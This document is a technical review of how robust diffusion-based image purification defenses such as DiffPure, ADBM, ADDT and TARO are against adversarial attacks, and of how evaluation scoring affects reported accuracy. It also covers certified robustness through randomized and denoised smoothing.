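On ImageNet, at 4/255 and with eight runs per evaluation, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier scored 12.11% under worst-of-eight and 29.69% by majority. With DeiT-S, DiffPure scored 21.09% and 32.81%, and GDMP scored about the same, at 20.70% and 32.83%.

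Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selection of runs doesn't help. They argue that runs do not divide into fixed vulnerable and safe groups, because an accurate gradient steers the purifier itself toward wrong answers. Their majority-vote results support this conclusion. DiffHammer succeeded on only three more pictures out of 256 than the standard attack on DiffPure, and it did much worse than the standard attack on GDMP.

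They attribute the differences in the worst-of-ten column to random variation, but on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more pictures than the standard attack did, a gap of more than two standard errors. DiffHammer was designed for worst-of-N scoring, where fooling a minority of runs is enough, so its theory predicts a gain there and none under a majority vote. On GDMP it gained nothing under either score. These results suggest that selection can help a little when an attacker has a limited number of resubmissions, but is poorly suited to attacking a majority vote.

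### When the evaluator counts a failure

"Worst of ten" understates how many chances these attacks had to succeed. DiffHammer tests the picture ten times at every step and reports the lowest score over all steps. Kassis and colleagues' attacks also test it at every step and stop at the first success. Over 100 steps, that allows up to 1,000 runs on slightly different versions of the picture. If the misread rate stayed at 0.5% throughout, the chance of at least one misreading would be about 5% in ten runs and 99% in 1,000.

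This probably explains why BPDA did as well as PGD in the worst-of-ten column at 4/255, although the defense's average accuracy was 6 points higher under BPDA. With so many tries, chance misreads can make up for a poor gradient. Majority votes are also vulnerable if the attack stops at the first wrong vote. When 30% of runs misread a picture, a vote of ten has at least six wrong answers only 5% of the time, but 100 votes would include at least one failure 99% of the time. A service would face this risk only from an attacker who submitted every intermediate picture, rather than just the final picture ten times.

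A chance misclassification can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found this problem in AutoAttack's version for random defenses. The attack treated a picture as broken after one misclassification and kept the altered picture as the final adversarial example. When the defense ran again, it often classified that picture correctly.

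Their fix tests each candidate adversarial example 20 times and keeps the one that the defense classifies correctly least often. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws per step. For two other diffusion purifiers, accuracy fell by 10 and 11 points. The fault may therefore account for part of the 17-point gap between AutoAttack and PGD in Lee and Kim's tests.

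Kassis and colleagues define the 20-run test differently, counting the attack as successful if any of 20 purifications fails. Scored that way, with 20 attack steps and 10 draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 30.86% and GDMP's was 10.55%. They compare these results with Liu and colleagues' 56.25% and 40.97%, and credit the lower accuracies to better gradients.

The comparison probably mixes two ways of scoring. If a picture had counted as broken after any failure in 20 runs, the 56.25% should have been well below the PGD result, but the two are about equal. In a longer PGD attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws, Liu and colleagues measured 48.93% for DiffPure. That is within a point of the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues got from a single run, so there is little difference left for faulty gradients to explain.

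### Fixing the number of runs

Du and colleagues tried to remove the effect of chance from the score. They treat the defense as a deterministic classifier whose raw class scores are the average over infinitely many runs:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

Here T(x) is one random purification of x. They approximate F by averaging the scores of a fixed number of runs, which they call replicates. This is close to a majority vote, except that runs with extreme scores count for more.

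Their attack saves its finished pictures, so the evaluator can change the number of replicates without repeating an attack that takes days. For the energy-based purifier, rescoring takes 27 seconds per picture, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. The attack also avoids scoring pictures as soon as they are misclassified. In the example Du and colleagues plot, the classifier's loss was much lower at that moment than later in the attack, so the picture had only just crossed into the wrong class.

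To choose the number of replicates, they purified each attacked picture with 1, 20, 50 and 100 of them and repeated each test ten times. They then checked whether the correct class's score was clearly separate from the highest score among the wrong classes. This was true of more pictures as the number of replicates rose, and they settled on 50 as a compromise between stability and computing time. In their three runs of one attack on 60 pictures, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 5.4 points with one replicate and 1.7 with 50.

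With 50 replicates, DiffPure's clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. As in the worked example, averaging helps on pictures that most runs classify correctly and hurts on the rest. At the smaller l2 budget of 0.5, where the attack was less successful, averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 70.00% to 77.65%. It also raised accuracy in a rerun of DiffAttack at 8/255, from 55.49% to 61.57%.

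Averaging 50 runs of DiffPure takes 5,000 network calls per picture, or nearly nine minutes at the speed Nie and colleagues measured. Few services could spend that long on a picture, so the 42.75% figure applies to a defense that people are unlikely to deploy in this form. It also doesn't measure the effect of resubmitting a picture, since averaging is meant to make the answer the same every time.

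### One purifier under different scores

These results are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one of the two WideResNet classifiers.

| What counts as a failure | Attack | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run is wrong | PGD, 200 steps | 48.93% | Liu and colleagues |
| One run is wrong | AutoAttack's PGD, 100 steps | 45.69% | Du and colleagues |
| The average of 50 runs is wrong | AutoAttack's PGD, 100 steps | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |
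| The majority of 10 runs is wrong | AutoAttack, 100 steps | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Any of 20 runs is wrong | 20 steps | 30.86% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Any of 10 runs is wrong, at any step | DiffHammer | 22.66% | Wang and colleagues |
| Any of 10 runs is wrong, at any step | AutoAttack, 100 steps | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Any of 10 runs is wrong, at any step | DiffHammer with DiffGrad | 10.16% | Kassis and colleagues |

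The four results scored on one run or on a combined answer are within 10 points of each other, although three groups produced them with separate code. The results that count a failure on any run are 9 to 39 points lower. Two papers can therefore report that DiffPure keeps 43% and 17%, and both be right.

The gap also shows that pictures differ widely in how often DiffPure misreads them. If every attacked picture had the same 54% misread rate, single-run accuracy would be 46% and worst-of-ten accuracy about 0.04%. The measured worst-of-ten accuracy is 17.19%, so DiffPure must almost never misread some of the attacked pictures. If evaluators published how many of 50 runs misread each finished adversarial example, readers could estimate all four scores from one experiment.

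## What robustness diffusion purification keeps, and what produces it

With accurate gradients and one run per picture, DiffPure still classifies 43% to 48% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 8/255, while the classifier alone gets 0%. Researchers disagree about what produces this robustness. Nie and colleagues argue that the added noise washes out the perturbation and the denoiser then restores a natural picture close to the original. Liu and colleagues credit the random draws, which hide the best attack direction. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attribute part of the robustness to the draws and the rest to the denoiser's tendency to shrink small differences between pictures.

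The source of the protection matters to someone building a purifier, because protection that comes from randomness depends on keeping the random draws secret, while protection that comes from the denoiser should improve with a better denoiser.

### Purified pictures end up farther from the original

In Liu and Wei's tests, purification moved attacked pictures further from the clean ones, contrary to the claim that it brings them back. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance between attacked pictures and their originals was 1.08 before purification with DDPM and 3.64 after. The largest change to any single pixel value rose from 8 levels to about 80, and SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with DDIM, on ImageNet, under other attacks, and when random noise replaced the attack.

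Most of that distance comes from the purifier's randomness rather than the attack. The purifier redraws fine detail differently on every run, so its outputs for a single picture already scatter by about 3.3 around their average. Liu and Wei estimate that the purifier's own noise affects the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do. The classifier still labels most images correctly after their detail is redrawn, with clean accuracy of about 86%.

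The measurements therefore show that purification doesn't work by undoing the attacker's change pixel by pixel, but it could still work by moving attacked pictures toward natural pictures in general. Liu and Wei tested this possibility with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of pictures. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set, but across samplers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robustness.

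### An attacker who knows the random draws

Liu and colleagues measured the role of randomness by giving the attacker the exact noise the purifier would use at test time. This makes the pipeline deterministic, so the attacker can run PGD on it without averaging over noise draws. They used a DDPM purifier with a smaller network than DiffPure's and attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| What the attacker knows, besides the networks | Robust accuracy |
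|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added while denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing the initial noise to the attacker lowered DDPM's robustness by less than 2 points, while DDIM, which has no other source of randomness, lost almost all its robustness. If the initial noising were the main defense, the two should have been affected about equally. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier mainly uses randomness to evade effective attacks and is poor at removing perturbations.

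The 16.80% is probably still too high, because the attack took only 20 steps. When the attacker didn't have the noise, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 and the number of draws from 10 to 20 lowered the same purifier's accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%.

Liu and Wei ran a similar test with their own DDPM purifier. Accuracy was 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. They attribute most of the reported robustness to randomness, but the 48-point fall from 71.9% overstates its share, since stronger attacks that don't know the noise already reduce DiffPure's accuracy to between 43% and 48%. Compared with that range, hiding the noise adds 20 to 25 points. Their ImageNet figure of 29.5% with known noise comes from BPDA, which is weak against diffusion purifiers, so an attack with a better gradient would probably lower it.

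### How the denoiser shrinks a perturbation

The accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise has to come from the purifier itself. Liu and Wei explain it with a compression rate. Fix the noise, purify a clean picture x and a slightly changed copy x + η, and compare the distance between the outputs with the distance between the inputs:

compression rate = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

For DDPM with 100 steps the rate is 0.231, so purification shrinks a random change of length 1 to about 0.23. This is consistent with the growing distances above, because here both pictures go through the purifier with the same noise, so they move a long way together.

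| Purifier | Steps | Compression rate | Accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 100 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

In the table, stronger compression nearly always goes with higher accuracy. Liu and Wei also predict the accuracy without attacking the purifier. At a compression rate of 0.231, a budget of 8 levels shrinks to about 1.8, so the predicted accuracy is the share of pictures on which the bare classifier withstands a perturbation of that size. They predicted 26.0% for DDPM at 100 steps and measured 23.7%. For DDIM they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. Their prediction for DDPM without the initial noise, 40.9%, was 6 points too high, probably because they measured compression on random changes, while an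 attacker looks for the changes that the purifier compresses least.

The initial noising step does very little to shrink the perturbation. It scales down the picture and the perturbation together by about 5%, and the denoiser is responsible for the rest of the shrinking. Liu and Wei show that a denoising step shrinks differences between inputs wherever the learned score points inward from all sides. The shrinking is strongest along directions in which natural pictures hardly vary, as in the simple case that Nie and colleagues worked out.

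Nie and colleagues' account is therefore partly right. The denoiser removes changes that natural pictures rarely contain, as a projection would. But it returns a different natural picture from the original, and which picture it returns depends on the noise.

### Whether hidden randomness counts as robustness

Liu and Wei call the part of the robustness that depends on hidden noise "gradient masking", the term for defenses that merely make the attacker's gradient useless. Averaging the attack over noise draws doesn't remove this robustness, because the attack then targets the typical run, while the evaluator tests a particular one. The perturbation from the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one Liu and Wei found when they knew the noise. Perturbations built for two different known draws had a correlation of 0.08.

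The term is misleading here. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to repair a gradient that random draws had made unreliable, and a more accurate gradient would break such a defense. But even with an exact gradient, an attacker who doesn't know the draw can do no better than the perturbation that works on the largest share of draws. The usual definition of a white-box attack keeps fresh randomness secret from the attacker, so accuracy that survives the best such perturbation is real robustness.

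Du and colleagues' test of DiffPure with 50 averaged runs supports this. Averaging makes the answer nearly deterministic, so the attacker optimizes almost the same function that the evaluator tests. Accuracy was still 42.75%, which a lucky draw can't explain. Each run has its own weak direction, and the low correlations mean that a perturbation aimed at one run is mostly ineffective against the others. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they optimized one perturbation against 128 known draws. The loss rose much less than it did for a perturbation tailored to a single draw.

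This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the random noise, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn the seed of the random number generator. If a service fixes its seed to make its answers reproducible, its robustness falls from roughly 45% to 17%, so a builder should draw fresh, unpredictable noise for every query.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack through the whole purifier acts on the score network as well as the classifier. This is another argument against the purification account, because if the attacker can influence every denoising step, no stage is a neutral filter.

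The theorem does not determine how much influence the attacker has within the budget. Suppose a purifier shrinks every change to a fifth of its size, and the best attack on the classifier alone lowers its score by 10ε. With the purifier, the same attack lowers the score by 2ε. If the picture's score is 3ε above the threshold, no perturbation within the budget changes the classification, even though the gradient passes through the purifier exactly as the theorem describes.

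The experiments fit this interpretation, since DiffPure's accuracy under exact gradients levels off well above 0%. The theorem is a good reason to differentiate through the entire purifier, but only measurements can show how robust a particular purifier is.

### Low-frequency attacks with a perceptual limit

*DiffBreak* also reports an attack that leaves diffusion purifiers with 0% to 3% accuracy, even when the defense takes a majority vote. The attack uses low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the picture, instead of fine speckle. It doesn't limit the change to each pixel value, but keeps the result looking similar to the original by using a perceptual measure, which compares the features a trained network extracts from the two pictures.

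The compression results suggest why this works so well. Gradual changes across a picture resemble the differences between natural pictures, which a denoiser mostly preserves.

A defender can object that this changes the threat model. Nie and colleagues claimed robustness for a budget of 8/255, and an attack that is allowed to exceed that budget can't refute the claim. A perceptual measure is also less reliable than a norm for judging whether people would still give the picture the same label. An evaluator would also have to run the attack on adversarially trained networks to learn whether purifiers are unusually weak against it.

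But Nie and colleagues also presented purification as protection against attacks the defender had not prepared for, and this is such an attack. The result therefore does not change the 43% to 48% figures at 8/255, but it is strong evidence against relying on this kind of purifier when attackers can choose how to alter the picture.

### Training the denoiser on attacks: ADBM and ADDT

Two later methods fine-tune a purifier's diffusion model on attacked pictures and leave the classifier unchanged, so both apply a form of adversarial training to the purifier.

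Li and colleagues call their version an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). During training, the noisy picture at time t also contains part of a perturbation δ:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + c(t) · δ

c(t) = α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / ( √α(t) · (1 − α(t*)) )

At t*, where denoising starts, c(t) equals √α(t*), so the perturbation has faded only as much as the image has. At t = 0 it is gone. The network learns to recover the clean x from this mixture, so it removes the perturbation gradually along with the noise. Training finds δ with three steps of PGD through the denoiser and the classifier, keeping t and the noise fixed within each training step to avoid averaging over draws. Dropping the classifier, the fixed t or the fixed noise removed most of the benefit.

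Li and colleagues prove that ADBM removes the perturbation perfectly if its training loss reaches zero. The loss can't reach zero in practice, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one and the network cannot identify which of them did.

With five DDIM steps, ADBM scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and DiffPure scored 42.2%, both under the strong attack that Li and colleagues used on DiffPure. The standard deviations are about 2 points each, so the gain is probably real but modest.

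Liu and colleagues' adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) also finds perturbations that raise a fixed classifier's loss on the denoised picture. It then replaces each entry of the perturbation with a Gaussian random number of the same rank, so the largest entry gets the largest number, and so on. This keeps the perturbation's pattern but makes its values look like the Gaussian noise diffusion models are normally trained on. ADDT then mixes the converted perturbation with ordinary noise, and the perturbation makes up at most 9% of the mixture's variance. Training on plain l-infinity perturbations instead gave slightly more robustness on CIFAR-10 but a much worse image generator.

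| Purifier (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Attack, with full gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with five DDIM steps, ADBM | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| DiffPure, ADDT | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% | 62.11% |
| DiffPure, ADDT | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.93% | 55.76% |
| DiffPure, ADDT | AutoAttack, corrected for random defenses | 56.25% | 58.20% |
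| Purifier with a newer diffusion model (EDM), ADDT | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 62.50% | 66.41% |

ADDT's best accuracy, 69.63% with the EDM model and a larger classifier, was measured only with the 20-step attack. Liu and colleagues also attacked three purifiers with 200 steps, which lowered ADDT's accuracy on them by 5 to 7 points, so a longer attack would probably lower the 69.63% too. The size of ADDT's gain is also uncertain, since it is about 7 points under PGD but only 2 under the corrected AutoAttack.

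ADDT also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, which suggests that the denoiser became better at removing perturbations. However, it made almost no difference on the full ImageNet task at 4/255, where accuracy under the longer attack was 35.31% before fine-tuning and 35.83% after.

Liu and colleagues also suggest making the purifier more random, so that the attacker's gradients vary more. Adding an extra noisy correction to each denoising step raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but cut its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. Noisy gradients hamper short attacks most, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with random transformations, so this test doesn't show whether the defense is stronger or the attack is just slower.

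### Optimizing the picture at test time: AMRM-Pure and TARO

Other recent purifiers clean a picture by searching for a better one. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a masked autoencoder, a network that sees some patches of a picture and fills in the hidden ones. Attention weights determine how much the network uses each visible patch. For a clean picture, these weights favour patches similar to the missing one, but an attack that people can hardly see shifts them to distant, unrelated patches, and the reconstruction fails.

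Dou and colleagues can't measure the shift directly at test time because they don't have the clean picture. They prove that, apart from some constant terms, a large shift must raise the reconstruction error, so they adjust the submitted picture to keep its patches consistent with each other. One variant uses an ordinary masked autoencoder, and another uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also works on masked patches. They report state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet.

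The argument has the same gap as PixelDefend's. Attacks disturb the consistency of the patches when they aren't designed to preserve it, but an adaptive attacker can add consistency to the objective. Readers should check that the attack's gradient passed through the whole cleaning loop before relying on the results.

TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeats the following steps:

1. Add noise to the current picture at two or three different levels.
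2. Denoise each copy in a single step. The copy with little noise gives a fine estimate u_f that keeps detail but may keep the perturbation too. The copy with more noise gives a coarse estimate u_c that has lost more of both.
3. Combine the two as u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), and move the picture toward the result.

With γ = 1 the target is the fine estimate. In the paper's experiments, γ = 1.5 worked best against l-infinity attacks. This value exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations from the same group's earlier purifier, AAOpt, so it needs examples of attacks in advance.

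| Purifier (CIFAR-10, 8/255 for the first two attacks) | PGD, 20 steps, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% | not given |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% | not given |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

TARO-2's headline accuracy of 88.27% comes from a 20-step attack that backpropagates through a one-step approximation of the purifier. When the attack used the full gradient, accuracy fell to 71.09% on 128 pictures, so 88.27% should not count as TARO-2's robust accuracy.

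Even the full-gradient column is doubtful. It relies on AutoAttack, which overestimates the robustness of random defenses unless the evaluator corrects how it selects its final pictures. On Score-Opt-O, an earlier purifier that also optimizes the picture, the full-gradient attack should have been stronger than the approximate one, but it left accuracy 9 points higher. Li and colleagues' 200-step attack left 13.28% accuracy on a purifier they list as "Diff+ScoreOpt", which is probably the same method or a close variant. A 61-point gap on a purifier so similar to TARO is a strong reason to rerun TARO under their attack.

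Wesego and Rooshenas did check one other possible fault. TARO treats its target as a constant during each update, which could block the attacker's gradient. TARO-2 still scored 86.51% without this feature, but they measured this with the 20-step PGD test, and a weak attack can miss a fault in both versions.

The low-frequency attack reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO-2-AA kept 90.10%, averaged over three trials on 64 pictures. Examples built against the DiffPure-style purifier also failed to transfer, leaving TARO-2-AA at 94.7%. TARO-2-AA may remove gradual changes that DiffPure preserves. But 90.10% is within about 3 points of its clean accuracy and higher than its score under the norm-bounded AutoAttack, so the attack may have failed to optimize through the search. An independent test with more steps and verified gradients would settle which explanation is right.

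### Comparison with adversarial training

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 73.71% at 8/255, or 75.28% with MeanSparse. Among the purifiers above that were tested against a 200-step attack with full gradients, DiffPure with ADDT scores highest, at 55.76%. Adversarial training therefore leads by about 18 points at this budget. An adversarially trained network also needs only one pass through the classifier, while ADBM adds five calls to a large diffusion network, or one call if the user accepts a slightly lower score.

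The comparison between adversarial training and purification changes when the attack differs from the one used in training. Li and colleagues tested several defenses under three norms, using the same classifier architecture. They attacked the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack and the purifiers with their own 200-step attack. The network had trained only on l-infinity attacks, with about 50 million generated images.

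| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | l2, 1 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

The purifiers do worse than the adversarially trained network against the attack it trained on, but much better against the other two. Nie and colleagues claimed this advantage on unseen attacks using a weaker attack, and it holds under a stronger one. A defender who knows to expect l2 attacks can still train a network against them. At the smaller l2 budget of 0.5, such a network scored 85.1% in Lee and Kim's comparison, while ADDT's version of DiffPure scored 76.66% under the 20-step attack.

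Purifiers also work well against attackers who don't know a purifier is in use. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three query-based attacks and one transfer attack. ADBM averaged 93.2% accuracy, DiffPure 92.2% and the best adversarially trained network 81.4%. Randomness hampers query-based attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker, but they are relevant to a service whose attackers mostly reuse examples made for other models.

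## Getting a guarantee from added noise, a denoiser and a vote

The robust accuracies so far are upper bounds from attacks, but randomized smoothing gives a provable lower bound. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A theorem gives a distance within which no attack can change that label. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defense, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A denoiser can clean each noisy copy before it is classified.

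### The radius and why it holds

Let f be any classifier, σ the standard deviation of the noise on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and p the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within an l2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

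To see why, suppose that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda". An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so many of the copies that f might receive are about as likely as before. The attacker gains most if f's mistakes all lie where the move makes copies more common. Of all classifiers that call 90% of the original cloud "panda", the worst one divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share of "panda" answers is

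Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

This share is 78% for a move of length 0.25, 61% for 0.5 and 50% for 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the bound holds whatever the weights of f are. It also holds for any attack, because the formula depends only on the length of δ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius can't be enlarged without knowing more about f than its label probabilities.

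Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius for that limit. Otherwise abstain.

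If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "panda", the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 out of 1,000, it would be about 0.55. Even if all the copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000.

The certificate also applies to a picture that may already have been attacked. If the system certifies a radius of 0.63 around the submitted picture, and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original would have received the same label.

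### How small a radius of 0.64 is

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by the same amount gives an l2 length of √3072, or about 55, times that amount. An l2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to 0.64 / 55 = 0.0116, or about 3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74, and certifying that radius with σ = 0.5 would require more than 99.97% of the noisy copies to receive the same label.

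The same radius covers a smaller uniform change in larger images. An ImageNet image has roughly 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety against a change of only a third of one pixel level in every value. A change of 4/255 in every value has a length of about 6.1.

The same radius covers larger changes to fewer values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 can change 100 values by 25 levels each.

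### Putting a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

The formula holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy pictures correctly. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such noise, so p is small and the system usually abstains or gives the wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy pictures.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) kept the pretrained classifier f and put a denoiser D in front of it, so that the vote runs over f(D(x + noise)). A separate denoiser was trained for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label worked better than training it to reconstruct the pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, denoising raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50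 at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The defender doesn't need the classifier's weights. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers on substitute networks and used them to certify four commercial image services.

A diffusion model is already a denoiser, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published one without any further training. They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to an unfaded picture, while a diffusion model expects a picture faded by √α(t), so they multiply the noisy picture by √α(t) and choose the time t at which

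σ² = (1 − α(t)) / α(t)

The model's pixel scale ranges from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 and α(t) must be 0.5. The schedule that DiffPure uses reaches this value at t ≈ 0.26, whereas DiffPure itself uses t = 0.1. The model then predicts the clean picture in one step.

Carlini and colleagues found that one denoising step gave better accuracy than the full random sampling process, which produced sharper pictures but sometimes invented details from another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 72.3% accuracy with a normally trained diffusion model and 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level. A deterministic sampler with 35 network calls did better than one step, so random sampling with many steps loses accuracy because of the fresh randomness it adds.

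DensePure instead uses that randomness. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, run the random denoising process 40 times on each noisy copy, with 10 steps per run, and take a vote over the 40 labels. They prove that a perfect diffusion model would return each clean picture z with probability proportional to

p(z) · exp( −‖z − x̃‖² / 2σ² )

where x̃ is the noisy copy and p(z) is how common z is in the data. A single run may land on a picture of the wrong class, but the vote favours the class with the most plausible pictures nearby. Their ablations fit this account. Taking more steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote and raised it with the vote.

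### Certified accuracies

The tables give certified accuracy in percent. Each figure is for whichever noise level did best at that radius.

| ImageNet, l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, one diffusion step | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
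| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

| CIFAR-10, l2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, one diffusion step | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
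| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

A deployed system must use one noise level, so it can't match a whole row of the table. With σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system certifies 67.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 38.1% at 1.5. It certifies none at 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 noisy copies at this noise level is about 1.6.

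Part of the jump from 33% to 71.1% on ImageNet comes from a stronger classifier pretrained on a larger set of images, but the diffusion model also helped. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, one-step diffusion denoising with a Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained only on ImageNet reached 48% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75, compared with 20% for Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses an error in the one-step denoiser. The denoiser misjudges the noise, so its output differs from the clean pictures that the classifier was trained on. To make this error as harmful as possible, the method moves each random draw of noise in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised picture. It then trains the classifier on the results.

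Hedayatnia and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, but their table leaves out DensePure, which scored higher at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points and the two methods can't be ranked. On CIFAR-10, their method leads clearly at a radius of 1.0, but not all of the lead comes from the new training. Their rerun of ordinary fine-tuning reached 42.8%, above the 35.5% that Carlini and colleagues reported with a different classifier.

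### Why the guarantee survives a strong attacker

The first evidence for JPEG compression, Defense-GAN and DiffPure came from attacks that failed, but a certificate doesn't depend on any attack. The proof relies on the noise and the vote, and the denoiser is part of f, about which the theorem assumes nothing. Even an attacker with the denoiser's exact gradient can't change the outcome of the vote within the certified radius. Salman and colleagues use their denoisers to remove only Gaussian noise of a known strength, not the adversarial perturbation.

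A bad denoiser therefore can't produce a false certificate. If it invents details or blurs away the panda, fewer noisy copies receive the right label, so p falls, the radius shrinks and the measured accuracy drops.

The theorem also allows f to be random, so it covers both DensePure's inner sampling and DiffPure. DiffPure's first step is the same scaled noising, with σ equal to 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a large enough vote over its runs is a smoothed classifier with its own small certificate. If 99% of the runs agree, the radius is about 0.40. Certifying a perturbation of length 1.74 would require agreement so close to 100% that no feasible number of runs could establish it. The evidence for DiffPure's robustness at 8/255 therefore comes only from attacks.

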